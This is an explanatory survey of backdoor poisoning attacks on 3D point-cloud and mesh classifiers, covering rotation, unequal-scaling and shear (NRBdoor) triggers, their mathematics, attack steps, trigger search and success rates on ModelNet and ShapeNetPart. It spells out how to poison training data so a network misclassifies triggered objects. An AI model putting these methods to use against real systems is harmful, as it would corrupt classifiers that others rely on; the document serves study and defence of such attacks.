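# Rotation, scaling and local deformation as backdoor triggers in 3D point clouds

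## Point clouds, data poisoning and triggers that add no points

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surface of an object or scene. Laser scanners on cars and depth cameras on robots produce point clouds, and software can sample them from computer-aided design (CAD) models. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a point cloud. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants altered examples in the network's training data. The trained network then behaves normally unless an input has been changed in a particular way, called the trigger, in which case it returns the attacker's chosen label, called the target label.

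Research on backdoors in point clouds dates from 2021. One early trigger was a small ball of extra points near the object, the 3D counterpart of a sticker on a photograph. Other triggers move the object's existing points without adding any. The attacker rotates the whole object by a few degrees, stretches it more along one axis than another, or bends it smoothly.

### From a surface to a label

Most experiments prepare their data similarly. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, sampled 1,024 points from the faces of each CAD model, in proportion to face area, and rescaled the result to a unit sphere. Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *PointNet++*, moved the mean of each cloud to the origin and fitted the cloud inside a unit ball. Some attack papers use a unit cube instead.

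This normalisation limits what can serve as a trigger. If it runs after the attacker's change, centring cancels any shift of the whole object and rescaling cancels any uniform enlargement. A rotation survives, and so does a stretch that differs between axes, provided the rescaling uses one factor for all three.

A list of 1,024 points has 1,024! possible orders, and the label should be the same for all of them. PointNet achieves this with a maximum. It applies one small network h to the x, y and z of each point separately, keeps the largest value of each feature over the whole cloud, and passes the resulting vector to a second network γ that scores the classes:

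f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ(max h(xᵢ))

PointNet++ applies PointNet's operation inside small overlapping neighbourhoods, then to groups of neighbourhoods, so that it also picks up local detail. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, computes features on the links, and redraws the links after every layer. Backdoor experiments usually attack these three networks, and often a fourth called PointCNN.

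### The benchmarks and their standard pose

Wu, Song and colleagues (2014), in *3D ShapeNets*, built the ModelNet collection of 151,128 CAD models in 660 categories. They downloaded the models from the web, paid crowd workers to check the category labels, and then inspected each model by hand. ModelNet40 is a subset of 12,311 models in 40 categories, which researchers split into 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ModelNet10 covers ten of the categories. ShapeNetPart holds 16,881 shapes in 16 categories and comes from ShapeNet, the larger CAD repository that Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues (2015) described in *ShapeNet*. ShapeNetPart also has labels for object parts, which the classification attacks ignore.

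Most objects in these datasets stand in a standard pose, with chairs, for example, upright and facing the same way, which matters for triggers that turn or stretch an object. Chang and colleagues list consistent alignments among ShapeNet's annotations, and Princeton University, which hosts ModelNet, aligned the ModelNet10 models by hand. It is less clear whether ModelNet40 is aligned. Princeton's page mentions only cleaning for the original release and offers a separately aligned version. *FPNN* (2016) describes the ModelNet40 models as already aligned, while *RotationNet* (2016) treats ModelNet as unaligned. A fixed tilt is less distinctive if some clean objects are also tilted, so ModelNet10 and ShapeNetPart are clearer tests of a rotation trigger.

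Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, built ScanObjectNN from scans of real rooms. It has 2,902 objects in 15 categories, with holes, noise and pieces of background left in. They trained six networks on ModelNet40 and tested them on these scans, using the categories that the two datasets share. The most accurate, DGCNN, scored 49.3%. When they trained DGCNN on the scans, it scored 86.2% on objects cut cleanly from their surroundings and 78.1% on the hardest version of the data. A backdoor result on clean CAD shapes therefore needs testing on scans before anyone relies on it there.

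### What the attacker controls

Training a classifier takes a lot of labelled data, which the trainer may collect from many contributors. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) assume the attacker is one of these contributors. The attacker can submit samples but cannot see the other contributors' clean data, does not know which network the victim will train, and has no control over training. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) also assume the attacker does not know the network or control training. They make the setting more realistic by allowing the victim to filter or augment the samples before using them.

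The attack itself is simple:

1. The attacker picks a small share of training objects that do not belong to the target class.
2. The attacker applies the trigger to each of them and changes its label to the target label.
3. The victim trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned samples in the ordinary way.
4. After deployment, the attacker applies the same trigger to any object that the network should get wrong.

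In step 3, the victim trains the network without interference, minimising the usual loss over all samples. Most chairs in the training data are labelled "chair" and a few altered ones are labelled "toilet", so the network can lower the loss by learning to associate the alteration with "toilet".

Researchers describe such an attack with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger and the target label. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) kept it at or below 5% in *PointBA*, or at most about 490 objects on ModelNet40; Gao and colleagues used 10%, or about 980. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test samples that the network assigns to the target label. Clean accuracy is the poisoned network's accuracy on test samples without the trigger. It should stay close to the accuracy of a network trained on clean data, because a poor validation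 score may prompt the victim to look for the cause.

Gao and colleagues' results for a ball of extra points on ModelNet40 show how the numbers fit together:

| Network | Accuracy after clean training (%) | Clean accuracy after poisoning (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.1 | 86.4 | 99.8 |
| PointNet++ | 91.5 | 89.6 | 100 |
| DGCNN | 92.0 | 91.3 | 100 |
| PointCNN | 86.9 | 85.1 | 99.4 |

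The attack lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. A victim who never trained a clean version of the model for comparison would have little reason to notice the drop.

A low ASR needs more careful interpretation than a high one. Li and colleagues define the rate as an average over all test objects, which, read literally, includes objects already in the target class. Their target class in ModelNet10 is "table", which makes up 9.8% of the dataset, so a trigger with no effect could still score close to 10%.

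The attacks also differ in which classes the trigger is meant to work on. Xiang and colleagues poison objects from one source class and want the trigger to work on that class, for example so that pedestrians are classified as cars. Li and colleagues and Gao and colleagues poison objects from all the non-target classes and expect the trigger to work on any object. In nearly all of this work, one trigger leads to one target label. *STONE* (2025) says that attacks with many target labels had not previously been explored in point clouds.

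Li and colleagues also built a version for victims who check labels. It poisons only objects from the target class, so their labels stay correct. The trigger is still a ball of points, and rotation is used only to help the poisoning. The attacker first rotates each poisoned object to an angle at which a clean network finds its class hard to recognise, which makes the ball easier to learn than the object's shape. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, the ASR was 23.8% without rotation, 40.2% with a random rotation and 53.8% with an optimised one.

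### One formula for both kinds of trigger

Li and colleagues wrote added points and transformations as special cases of a single function:

G(X) = (I − Diag(δ))XA + Diag(δ)B

X is the original cloud, an n × 3 matrix with one row per point. A is a 3 × 3 matrix, and B is an n × 3 matrix of points that the attacker supplies. The vector δ holds a 0 or a 1 for each point, Diag(δ) is the n × n diagonal matrix with those values on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. If δᵢ is 0, the point xᵢ stays in the cloud and moves to xᵢA, and if δᵢ is 1, bᵢ replaces xᵢ.

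Setting A to the identity leaves the object where it was and swaps a few of its points for points of B:

G(X) = (I − Diag(δ))X + Diag(δ)B

This is the added-point trigger. If B describes a small ball, the ball appears beside the object. Li and colleagues limit the trigger to 5% of the points, or 51 out of 1,024. The formula replaces existing points rather than adding new ones, since the network takes a fixed number of them. Xiang and colleagues write the same idea as a plain union, X ∪ V, where V is the inserted cluster.

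Setting every entry of δ to 0 removes B altogether:

G(X) = XA

This is a transformation trigger, which moves the cloud's n points without adding or removing any. Li and colleagues chose a rotation matrix for A, but the formula also allows a matrix that stretches or shears the object.

The same paper bounds how far a trigger moves the cloud. Subtracting X from G(X) gives X(A − I) + Diag(δ)(B − XA), in which the matrix and the inserted points contribute separate terms. Let ‖·‖ stand for the sum of the lengths of the rows, so that ‖G(X) − X‖ is the total distance that the points travel. Then

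‖G(X) − X‖ ≤ σ(Aᵀ − I)‖X‖ + r‖δ‖₁

where σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, ‖δ‖₁ is the number of replaced points, and r is the greatest distance between an inserted point and the moved point it replaces. For a rotation by an angle ω, σ(Aᵀ − I) equals 2 sin(ω/2), or about 0.17 at 10°. A point one unit from the axis therefore moves by 0.17, and a point on the axis stays put.

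A ball trigger moves a few points a long way and leaves the rest of the cloud untouched. The moved points are all in one place, so a person may see them, and statistical outlier removal (SOR), a filter that deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, may catch them. A rotation moves nearly every point a little. Its total displacement can be larger than the ball's, but the object keeps its exact shape and there is no foreign cluster to find.

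### Why a network can learn a change to the whole shape

Xiang and colleagues considered moving existing points but decided against it. They reasoned that a good trigger should look the same in every poisoned sample, whereas the way a point moves depends on where it started. Displacements do vary in this way. A 10° rotation moves the tip of an aeroplane's wing much further than a point on a narrow vase. But the matrix A is the same for both objects, and a network can learn the regularity it produces.

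A rotation can act as a trigger because PointNet takes the raw x, y and z coordinates of each point as input and has no built-in invariance to rotation. In a dataset where clean chairs all face one way, a consistent 10° offset changes those coordinates consistently, and if the offset also predicts the label, the network learns it like any other useful feature. PointNet's max pooling may also help the trigger work. Qi and colleagues proved that the network's output for a given cloud depends on a limited set of critical points, which roughly trace the object's skeleton. A rotation moves these critical points themselves, while an inserted ball affects the output only if one of its points produces a larger value in some feature than all of the object's own points.

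Rotation also changes the local features that a network such as DGCNN uses. For each edge between neighbouring points, DGCNN takes as input the position xᵢ of one point and the offset xⱼ − xᵢ to the other. Wang and colleagues show that a network using only the offsets would be unaffected by a shift of the whole cloud. A rotation would still change its input, because it multiplies every offset by the same matrix A: xⱼA − xᵢA = (xⱼ − xᵢ)A.

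PointNet includes a small side network, called a T-net, that predicts a 3 × 3 matrix and applies it to the input to align objects. On its own, the T-net raised ModelNet40 accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.9%. It is also trained on the same labels as the rest of the network, so training on poisoned data gives it no reason to remove a tilt that helps predict the target label.

Other work confirms that ordinary networks depend heavily on pose. In *Learning Rotation-Invariant Representations of Point Clouds Using Aligned Edge Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), standard point-cloud networks lost much of their accuracy on rotations they had not been trained on, while networks designed to handle rotation did not. RotationNet, which classifies a 3D object from images taken at fixed viewpoints, scored 90% on aligned ShapeNet models and 38% on randomly rotated ones. After training on randomly rotated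 models, it scored 73% on them.

Sensitivity to pose is only a precondition for a backdoor. Li and colleagues tested the backdoor itself and found that a 10° turn gave an ASR above 93% on all four networks. The attack's success depends on how the victim trains the network. The original PointNet recipe uses rotation augmentation, turning each object by a random angle about its vertical axis, which can hide a fixed turn among many random ones. The DGCNN recipe scales and shifts objects but lists no rotation.

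### Rotations, affine maps and smooth warps

These triggers are still in regular use. *Information Blackhole* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends backdoors from classifiers to networks that reconstruct shapes, and sorts earlier attacks into inserted points, rotations and non-rigid deformations. *STONE* lists triggers that shift points along the surface's tangent planes separately from those that alter a cloud's frequency components.

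Triggers that add no points are best distinguished by how they affect distances within the object. A rotation is an isometry, so it keeps every distance and only changes the direction the object faces. An affine trigger also multiplies every point by one fixed matrix, but that matrix combines rotation with unequal stretch and shear, so lengths and angles change while straight edges stay straight. A smooth warp transforms different parts of the object differently. The best-known version, the weighted local transformation (WLT) that Gao and colleagues turned into a trigger, blends rotations and scalings centred on several anchor points. In general, no single matrix A in Li and colleagues' formula can reproduce it. Frequency-domain triggers can be grouped with the warps because they also move each point by its own amount.

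## A fixed orientation as the trigger

The simplest transformation trigger is a turn. Li and colleagues rotate every poisoned object by the same small angle about the same axis and give it the target label. They call the attack PointPBA-O, with the O for "orientation", and later papers call it PointBA-O or PointBA-Rotation. In the main version the angle θ is 10° and the axis is z, so a point (x, y, z) moves to

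(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z)

The attacker chooses only an axis, an angle and a target label, and doesn't need a neural network to design the trigger. Yang and colleagues put this attack in the same family as NRBdoor, a later attack based on noisy rotation.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for using orientation. 3D datasets usually align their objects or record each one's orientation, so an unusual orientation stands out. Real sensors also capture objects in many poses, so a slight tilt does not look suspicious. In their example, the poisoned network labels a car that tilts slightly upwards as a plant. The two reasons conflict, because a pose that is common in real scenes does not stand out.

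### Rotations that fool clean networks

*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier rotation attack that did not poison the training data. The attack searched for rotations that made trained networks misclassify test objects. Yue Zhao and Andrew Lim, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on PointBA.

The attack searches separately for each object. It describes a rotation by three angles, one per axis, and divides the space of possible angles into 64 boxes. It picks the box that looks most promising, draws a random rotation from it, and checks whether the network still gives the right label. It then uses the result to update its estimate for that box. This procedure is called Thompson sampling. With up to ten tries per object and no limit on the angles, the attack fooled four networks on 95.7% to 98.3%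 of the ModelNet40 objects that they had classified correctly before.

Small rotations succeeded much less often. Against PointNet, with up to 100 tries per object, the success rate was 98.2% when each angle could reach 22.5°, 69.5% at 11.25°, 18.0% at 5.6° and 5.5% at 2.8°. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 95% for the 2.8° range, but this is for a second attack, which starts from a rotation and then adjusts the matrix using the network's gradients. The adjustment distorts the object, and at the 2.8° range the matrices changed squared lengths by 29% on average in the worst-affected direction.

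The backdoor version is far more effective at small angles. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a fixed rotation of 2.5° sent 86.9% of test objects to the target label. The two experiments differ in their details, but the gap is too wide to be explained only by a weakness that clean networks already have. Training on the poisoned samples makes the network sensitive to a rotation it would otherwise mostly ignore. The backdoor also lets Li and colleagues use one rotation for every object and choose the label in advance, whereas Zhao and colleagues need repeated access to the network and a new rotation for each object, and they accept any wrong label.

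### How far the points move

In a rotation, each point travels along a circular arc around the axis. Take a point at distance r from the axis. Its old position, its new position and the nearest point on the axis form a triangle with two sides of length r and an angle θ between them. Cutting the triangle in half gives a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse r and angle θ/2, so the straight-line displacement is

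d = 2r sin(θ/2)

A point at distance r = 1 from the rotation axis moves by 0.087 for a 5° turn and by 0.174 for a 10° turn. A point at half that distance moves half as far.

The matrix form shows why a rotation keeps every distance inside the object. If x and y are two points written as rows, the rotation turns their difference into (x − y)A. A rotation matrix satisfies AAᵀ = I, so the squared length afterwards is

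(x − y)AAᵀ(x − y)ᵀ = ‖x − y‖²

When no points are inserted, Li and colleagues' bound on total displacement reduces to its first term, σ(Aᵀ − I)‖X‖. Point xⱼ moves by ‖(A − I)ᵀxⱼ‖, which is at most σ(Aᵀ − I)‖xⱼ‖ because the spectral norm σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Summing over all points gives the bound. For a rotation by θ about z, (A − I)ᵀ(A − I) is diagonal with entries 2 − 2cos θ, 2 − 2cos θ and 0. The largest entry equals 4 sin²(θ/2), and the spectral norm is its square root, 2 sin(θ/2), which matches the displacement of a point at r = 1.

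The bound is usually loose because it uses each point's distance from the origin, while the actual movement depends on the point's distance from the axis. For example, the point (0.6, 0, 0.8) is one unit from the origin but only 0.6 from the z-axis, so a 10° turn about that axis moves it by 0.105, compared with a bound of 0.174. For 1,024 points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the same turn produces a total movement of about 140, compared with a bound of 178. A ball trigger that relocates 51 points within the same sphere produces a total movement of at most 102, since no point can move further than the diameter of 2.

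The sphere also shows that total displacement is a limited measure of visibility. Rotating the sphere moves its points by 140 units in total but leaves its surface unchanged.

Rotating a cloud also shifts it sideways if the axis doesn't pass through its centre. Li and colleagues fit each cloud into a cube with coordinates from 0 to 1. If the attacker rotates the cloud about the z-axis in that frame, the axis runs along an edge of the cube, 0.71 from its centre, so a 10° turn moves the centre by 0.12. A network could use this shift as an extra clue, unless the victim centres the cloud afterwards.

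### Success by network, dataset, axis and target class

Li and colleagues tested the 10° turn on four networks and three datasets, at a poisoning rate of 5%. They trained each network from scratch for 200 epochs. The target labels, which they picked at random, were "table" in ModelNet10, "toilet" in ModelNet40 and "lamp" in ShapeNetPart. The ASR was above 93% in all twelve combinations:

| Network | ModelNet10 ASR (%) | ModelNet40 ASR (%) | ShapeNetPart ASR (%) |
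|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95.5 | 93.2 | 99.6 |
| PointNet++ | 95.2 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| DGCNN | 94.8 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| PointCNN | 95.8 | 93.1 | 100 |

The poisoning is hard to detect from the victim's validation score. The appendix of *PointBA*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, lists the accuracy of the same networks after clean training. Poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, for DGCNN on ShapeNetPart, and six of the twelve poisoned networks scored slightly higher than their clean counterparts. The attack also works at lower poisoning rates. With PointNet++ on ModelNet10, the ASR stayed above 90% except for some slightly lower values at rates of 3% and below.

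A more recent experiment gave similar results. In *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same 10° turn about z as a baseline for their own attack. They doubled the poisoning rate to 10%, changed the ModelNet40 target to "chair", and replaced PointCNN with a newer network, PointNext. The ASR was 94.8% to 96.7% on ModelNet40 and 96.8% to 98.8% on ShapeNetPart. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points.

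The rotation's higher ASR on ShapeNetPart may have little to do with that dataset's more consistent alignment, because other triggers also do better there. In Feng and colleagues' averages over four networks, the rotation's ASR was 2.4 points higher on ShapeNetPart than on ModelNet40, and that of Gao and colleagues' smooth warp was 3.3 points higher. ShapeNetPart has only 16 classes, and clean networks classify it much more accurately, which could explain the difference.

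The choice of axis makes little difference. In the appendix, Li and colleagues repeated the attack with 10° turns about the other two axes:

| Axis | ModelNet10 ASR (%) | ModelNet40 ASR (%) | ShapeNetPart ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| y | 99.6 | 98.6 | 97.7 |

On ModelNet10 and ModelNet40, these figures are higher than any the z-axis turn achieved in the main experiment. The gap between the axes is as large on ModelNet10, which is mostly furniture and has few round objects, as on ModelNet40. This suggests that symmetry is not the main cause, even though turning a round vase about its vertical axis leaves its surface unchanged and gives the network nothing to detect.

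Variation between runs is another possible explanation. Li and colleagues also tried every ModelNet10 class as the target, using PointNet++ and the z-axis turn. The ASR ranged from 95.8% for "chair" to 98.8% for "table". The main experiment used the same network and dataset, also with "table" as the target, but its ASR was 95.2%. If two runs of what looks like the same attack can differ by 3.6 points, gaps of a few points between axes, networks or target classes are weak evidence of real differences.

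The orientation attack's success varies little across target classes. Bathtubs make up 2.7% of ModelNet10 and chairs 22.2%, yet the attack works about equally well with either as the target. The success of the clean-label attack, which can only poison objects that already belong to the target class, ranged from 23.1% for "bathtub" to 64.5% for "chair". The orientation attack takes its samples from the other classes, so a small target class does not limit it.

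### How small the angle can be

Li and colleagues also varied the angle. The displacements in the middle column follow from the formula above:

| Angle | Displacement at r = 1 | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25° | 0.022 | 27.9 |
| 2.5° | 0.044 | 86.9 |
| 5° | 0.087 | 92.1 |
| 10° | 0.174 | 92.8 |
| 20° | 0.347 | 93.6 |
| 40° | 0.684 | 93.2 |

Their table does not identify the network or dataset, and its 10° figure matches none of the twelve in the main experiment, so the trend is more useful than the exact values. The ASR triples between 1.25° and 2.5° and is nearly flat from 5° onwards. Even the 27.9% at the smallest angle may overstate the effect, because some test objects may already belong to the target class.

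A 2.5° turn moves the points less than the usual gap between them. If 1,024 points cover a sphere of radius 1 evenly, neighbouring points are about 0.11 apart, while the turn moves the outermost points by only 0.044. Sampling also places the points at random, so no single point can reveal the turn. The network has to detect it from many points together, which CAD models make easy. For example, if a cabinet in standard pose has a side panel parallel to the y and z axes, every point on that panel has the same x coordinate. After a 2.5° turn about z, x varies by 0.044 along a panel one unit long, a slope that few clean cabinets have.

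Increasing the angle beyond 5° barely helps the attacker and makes the rotation easier to see. Feng and colleagues asked 20 viewers to rate how likely it was that someone had modified each object, and even objects rotated by only 10° averaged 3.33 on a five-point scale. The attack's success rate levels off at about 93%, so the trigger fails on the remaining objects for some reason other than too small an angle.

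### The same trigger in photographs

Rotation also works as a trigger in images. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) poisoned a classifier of German traffic signs by rotating photographs and relabelling them as "speed limit 20". Rotating an image normally leaves black triangles in the corners, which a network could learn instead of the angle, so they cropped each rotated sign from a larger original photograph. Point clouds have no rectangular border, so this problem does not arise in 3D.

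Four rotated stop signs in a training set of about 39,000 images were enough to make the model misclassify 69% of stop signs at 45°. The attack also worked on photographs of a real stop sign that Wu and colleagues rotated by hand, with an ASR above 94% in the best settings.

Small angles worked less well in photographs of signs than in point clouds. When Wu and colleagues rotated signs of every class and poisoned 1% of the training set, the attack success rate was 57.7% with a 15° trigger and about 80% with 30°, 45° and 90° triggers. They suggest that clean photographs already contain slightly tilted signs, which makes a 15° tilt hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

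### Objects that already lie at the trigger angle

Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a simple model that also helps with point clouds. Suppose the natural angles of clean objects follow a bell curve D centred on 0°, with standard deviation σ. The attacker turns a share ρ of the samples by an angle β, so their angles follow the same curve centred on β, called D_b. For an object at angle x, the best possible classifier gives the target label with probability

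P(target | x) = ρD_b(x) / [(1 − ρ)D(x) + ρD_b(x)]

At the trigger angle itself, the odds of the target label against the true one are ρ/(1 − ρ) × exp(β²/2σ²), ignoring the negligible cut-off of the bell curves at half a turn. The result depends on how large the trigger angle is relative to the natural spread. For a 10° trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, the formula gives:

| Natural spread σ | Probability of the target label at 10° (%) |
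|---|---|
| 2° | over 99.9 |
| 3° | 93.2 |
| 4° | 54.5 |
| 5° | 28.0 |
| 10° | 8.0 |

The target label becomes more likely only when the trigger angle exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations of the clean objects' orientation, so the attack depends on a standard pose. When clean objects vary by 10°, most training samples at the trigger angle are clean and correctly labeled, so training does not favor linking the angle to the target.

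If the poisoning rate was 5%, Li and colleagues' success rates of 27.9% at 1.25° and 86.9% at 2.5° both fit a very narrow spread in orientation, with σ between 0.6° and 0.8°. This estimate is rough, because a network that measures angles imprecisely would produce the same figures as a real spread in the data. Photographs of street signs vary more in orientation, which would explain why 15° is a weak trigger for them while 2.5° is a strong one for CAD models.

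Under this model, a poisoned network also gives the target label to an innocent object that happens to lie at the trigger angle, because nothing in its coordinates distinguishes it from an object that the attacker turned. Clean accuracy on an aligned test set does not reveal this, because hardly any test object lies at that angle. The effect can become visible when objects are less well aligned. Wu and colleagues poisoned an object detector so that it would label tilted bottles as people. Before poisoning, the detector correctly found 85.7% of the bottles that they had not rotated. With a 15° trigger, this fell to 69.0% at a poisoning rate of 1% and to 58.3% at 5%. With a 30° trigger, it stayed above 85%. A trigger close to the natural range of poses thus makes the attack easier to detect as well as less successful.

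Poisoned networks also respond to angles near the trigger. In the traffic-sign experiments, a 30° trigger had an ASR of at least 50% anywhere between 25° and 45°, and a 15° trigger worked best at 20°. The formula predicts this shift towards larger angles. As the angle moves further from 0°, clean samples become rarer faster than poisoned ones, so the odds of the target label keep rising. In practice, the training set contains few samples far beyond the trigger angle, and the ASR peaks only slightly past it. If point-cloud networks behave the same way, an attacker can be a few degrees off and still succeed, but more objects will set off the backdoor by accident.

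A victim can widen the spread of angles in the training data by rotating the objects at random. When Feng and colleagues trained PointNet++ on objects rotated by up to 10° about the z-axis, the attack success rate of the 10° trigger fell from 96.7% to 7.7%.

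## Unequal scaling and shear as the trigger

Stretching an object more along one axis than another changes its proportions, so the trigger survives rescaling to a unit ball. A cabinet twice as tall as it is wide becomes 2.4 times as tall as it is wide after a 20% vertical stretch, and rescaling preserves that ratio. Enlarging the object equally along every axis is a poor trigger, because rescaling cancels it.

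*Be Careful with Rotation* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, NRBdoor ("noisy rotation backdoor"), for both point clouds and meshes. A mesh joins its points into flat faces. Moving the existing points leaves all their connections in place, whereas adding a separate ball as a trigger can break the closed surface that many mesh networks require. Rotation alone almost always failed as a trigger on the mesh network MeshCNN, so Fan and colleagues looked for a matrix that also distorts the object.

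They start from the identity matrix I, which leaves an object unchanged, and add a 3 × 3 matrix N:

p′ = (I + N)p

Here p is a point written as a column of three coordinates. Fan and colleagues call N "noise", but the attacker chooses it once and applies it to every poisoned sample, which makes NRBdoor an affine trigger.

### Noise on and off the diagonal

The diagonal entries of N stretch or squash the object along the coordinate axes, while the off-diagonal entries mix the coordinates. For example, a 0.2 in the x row and z column shifts each point along x by a fifth of its height, which is a shear.

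A shear, however, combines a rotation with an unequal stretch along tilted directions, so it is not a separate kind of distortion. The table shows some simple cases. Its last column gives γ, the sum of all the entries of N, which Fan and colleagues use to measure the amount of noise.

| Entries of N | Effect on the object | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in all three diagonal places | Enlarges it by 10%, which rescaling cancels | 0.3 |
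| 0.2 in row x, column x | Stretches it by 20% along x | 0.2 |
| 0.2 in row x, column z | Stretches it by 1.105 and 0.905 along tilted directions and turns it by 5.7° | 0.2 |
| 0.1 in row x, column z, and 0.1 in row z, column x | Stretches it by 1.1 and 0.9 along the two diagonals, with no turn | 0.2 |
| 0.1 in row x, column z, and −0.1 in row z, column x | Turns it by 5.7° and enlarges it by 0.5% in the x–z plane | 0 |

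Fan and colleagues also list reflection among the effects of off-diagonal noise, but reflection requires a lot of noise. If the entries of the noise matrix N are all positive and add up to less than 1, I + N cannot turn an object into its mirror image.

### How the search works

Ideally, the attacker wants the matrix with the best combination of high ASR, high clean accuracy and low γ. Testing a matrix means training a network, so Fan and colleagues use a cheaper search:

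1. Fix γ, for example at 0.4, and divide it into units of 0.1.
2. Distribute the units over an empty 3 × 3 matrix, with probabilities that steer them towards the off-diagonal places. Repeat this to get 20 candidates.
3. Pick a candidate at random, apply it to 5% of the training set, change those labels to the target label, and train the victim's network for a short time. Score the candidate by its success on triggered test objects.
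4. Repeat step 3 five times and keep the candidate with the highest score.

The attacker keeps each training short on the assumption that a network learns a good trigger early. The search tries at most five of the 495 ways to distribute four units among nine places. Even so, the extra trials helped on Cubes, a set of 4,381 meshes in 22 classes. With MeshCNN as the victim, the ASR rose from 85% after one trial to 100% after five.

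The search also requires the attacker to have more access than a plain rotation does, because step 3 uses the victim's network and training data. That step also scores candidates on the same test set that Fan and colleagues use for their final results, so those results are slightly optimistic.

### Results on meshes and point clouds

On meshes, the attack worked with almost every network. Manifold40 is a repaired mesh version of ModelNet40, and Shrec16 is a small collection with 30 classes.

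| Dataset | Network | γ | Accuracy after clean training (%) | Clean accuracy after poisoning (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | MeshCNN | 0.4 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Cubes | SubdivNet | 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cubes | MeshWalker | 0.4 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Manifold40 | MeshNet | 0.9 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Manifold40 | SubdivNet | 0.8 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 99.1 |
| Manifold40 | MeshWalker | 0.9 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 97.2 |
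| Shrec16 | MeshCNN | 2.2 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| Shrec16 | MeshNet | 1.2 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Shrec16 | DiffusionNet | 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 86.7 |

Shrec16 needed far more noise than the other two datasets, and Fan and colleagues concede that this makes the trigger easy to see. They suspect the cause is the dataset's small size. It has 480 training meshes, so a 5% poisoning rate leaves only 24 examples for learning the trigger.

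They also varied the settings for MeshCNN on Cubes. The ASR rose with γ, reaching 100% at 0.4. Clean accuracy also fell when γ was below 0.3. Fan and colleagues suggest that a trigger this weak barely changes the object, so the poisoned samples act like ordinary labelling mistakes. At a γ of 0.5, poisoning 2% of the training set was enough for a 100% ASR.

Fan and colleagues tested NRBdoor on point clouds from ModelNet40 with a poisoning rate of 5%, and the ASR was above 93% on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. On DGCNN it was 97.1%, close to the 97.5% that Li and colleagues had reported for a 10° rotation. PointNet's clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2%, about four times the largest drop that Li and colleagues saw with rotation, while the other two networks lost less than one point. Fan and colleagues copied the figures for rival attacks from earlier papers rather than rerunning them, so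 small differences mean little. NRBdoor therefore has no clear advantage over plain rotation in ASR on point clouds, but it has the advantage of also working on meshes.

### A "noisy rotation" that is mostly a stretch

Later papers treat NRBdoor as a rotation attack. Yang and colleagues group it with Li and colleagues' orientation trigger. *iBA* (2024), which introduces a trigger made by an autoencoder, does the same and states that rotation augmentation easily defeats both attacks. NRBdoor's name suggests a rotation, but its matrix needs to be checked to see whether it is one.

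A paper at the CVPR 2026 conference, *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, gives a concrete example. It compares its own attack with NRBdoor, for which it uses a matrix K with rows (1, 0.1, 0.2), (0, 0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1). In Fan and colleagues' notation, K moves a point as follows:

(x, y, z) → (x + 0.1y + 0.2z, 0.9y, 0.1x + z)

Any such matrix can be written as K = RS, where S stretches the object along three perpendicular directions and R then rotates it. The stretch factors are the singular values of K, the square roots of the eigenvalues of KᵀK. Here KᵀK has rows (1.01, 0.10, 0.30), (0.10, 0.82, 0.02) and (0.30, 0.02, 1.04). Its eigenvalues are 1.339, 0.837 and 0.695, so the stretch factors are 1.16, 0.91 and 0.83. R rotates the object by only 4.2°.

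Most of the movement comes from the stretch. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the stretch alone moves them by 0.14 (root mean square) and the rotation alone by 0.06. Together they move the points by 0.15, about as much as a 10° rotation (0.14). Rescaling can correct the overall shrinkage of about 4%, but the largest stretch factor remains 1.39 times the smallest.

In a box whose edges follow the axes, the transformation narrows the angle between the x and z edges from 90° to 73°, because the longest stretch runs close to the diagonal between those axes. It narrows the angle between the x and y edges to 84°. Any rotation would leave both angles at 90°.

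These numbers weaken the case for calling the trigger natural. Fan and colleagues argue that rotation matrices in real systems contain errors, because sensors need calibration and software sometimes matches the wrong points when it aligns two scans. But a 17° change in a right angle seems very large for a calibration error. One of the alignment methods they mention, which uses singular value decomposition, always returns a pure rotation, so matching the wrong points gives the wrong angle but does not distort the object.

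The decomposition also casts doubt on the claim that rotation augmentation easily removes NRBdoor, since rotating a skewed box does not make its corners square again. In Fan and colleagues' own test, random rotation and scaling lowered the ASR by only about 5%.

### Why γ is a poor measure of distortion

Fan and colleagues describe γ as the distance between their matrix and the identity, but they calculate it by adding the signed entries of N, so positive and negative entries cancel. For K, the entries of N are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, so γ is 0.3, although their absolute values add up to 0.5.

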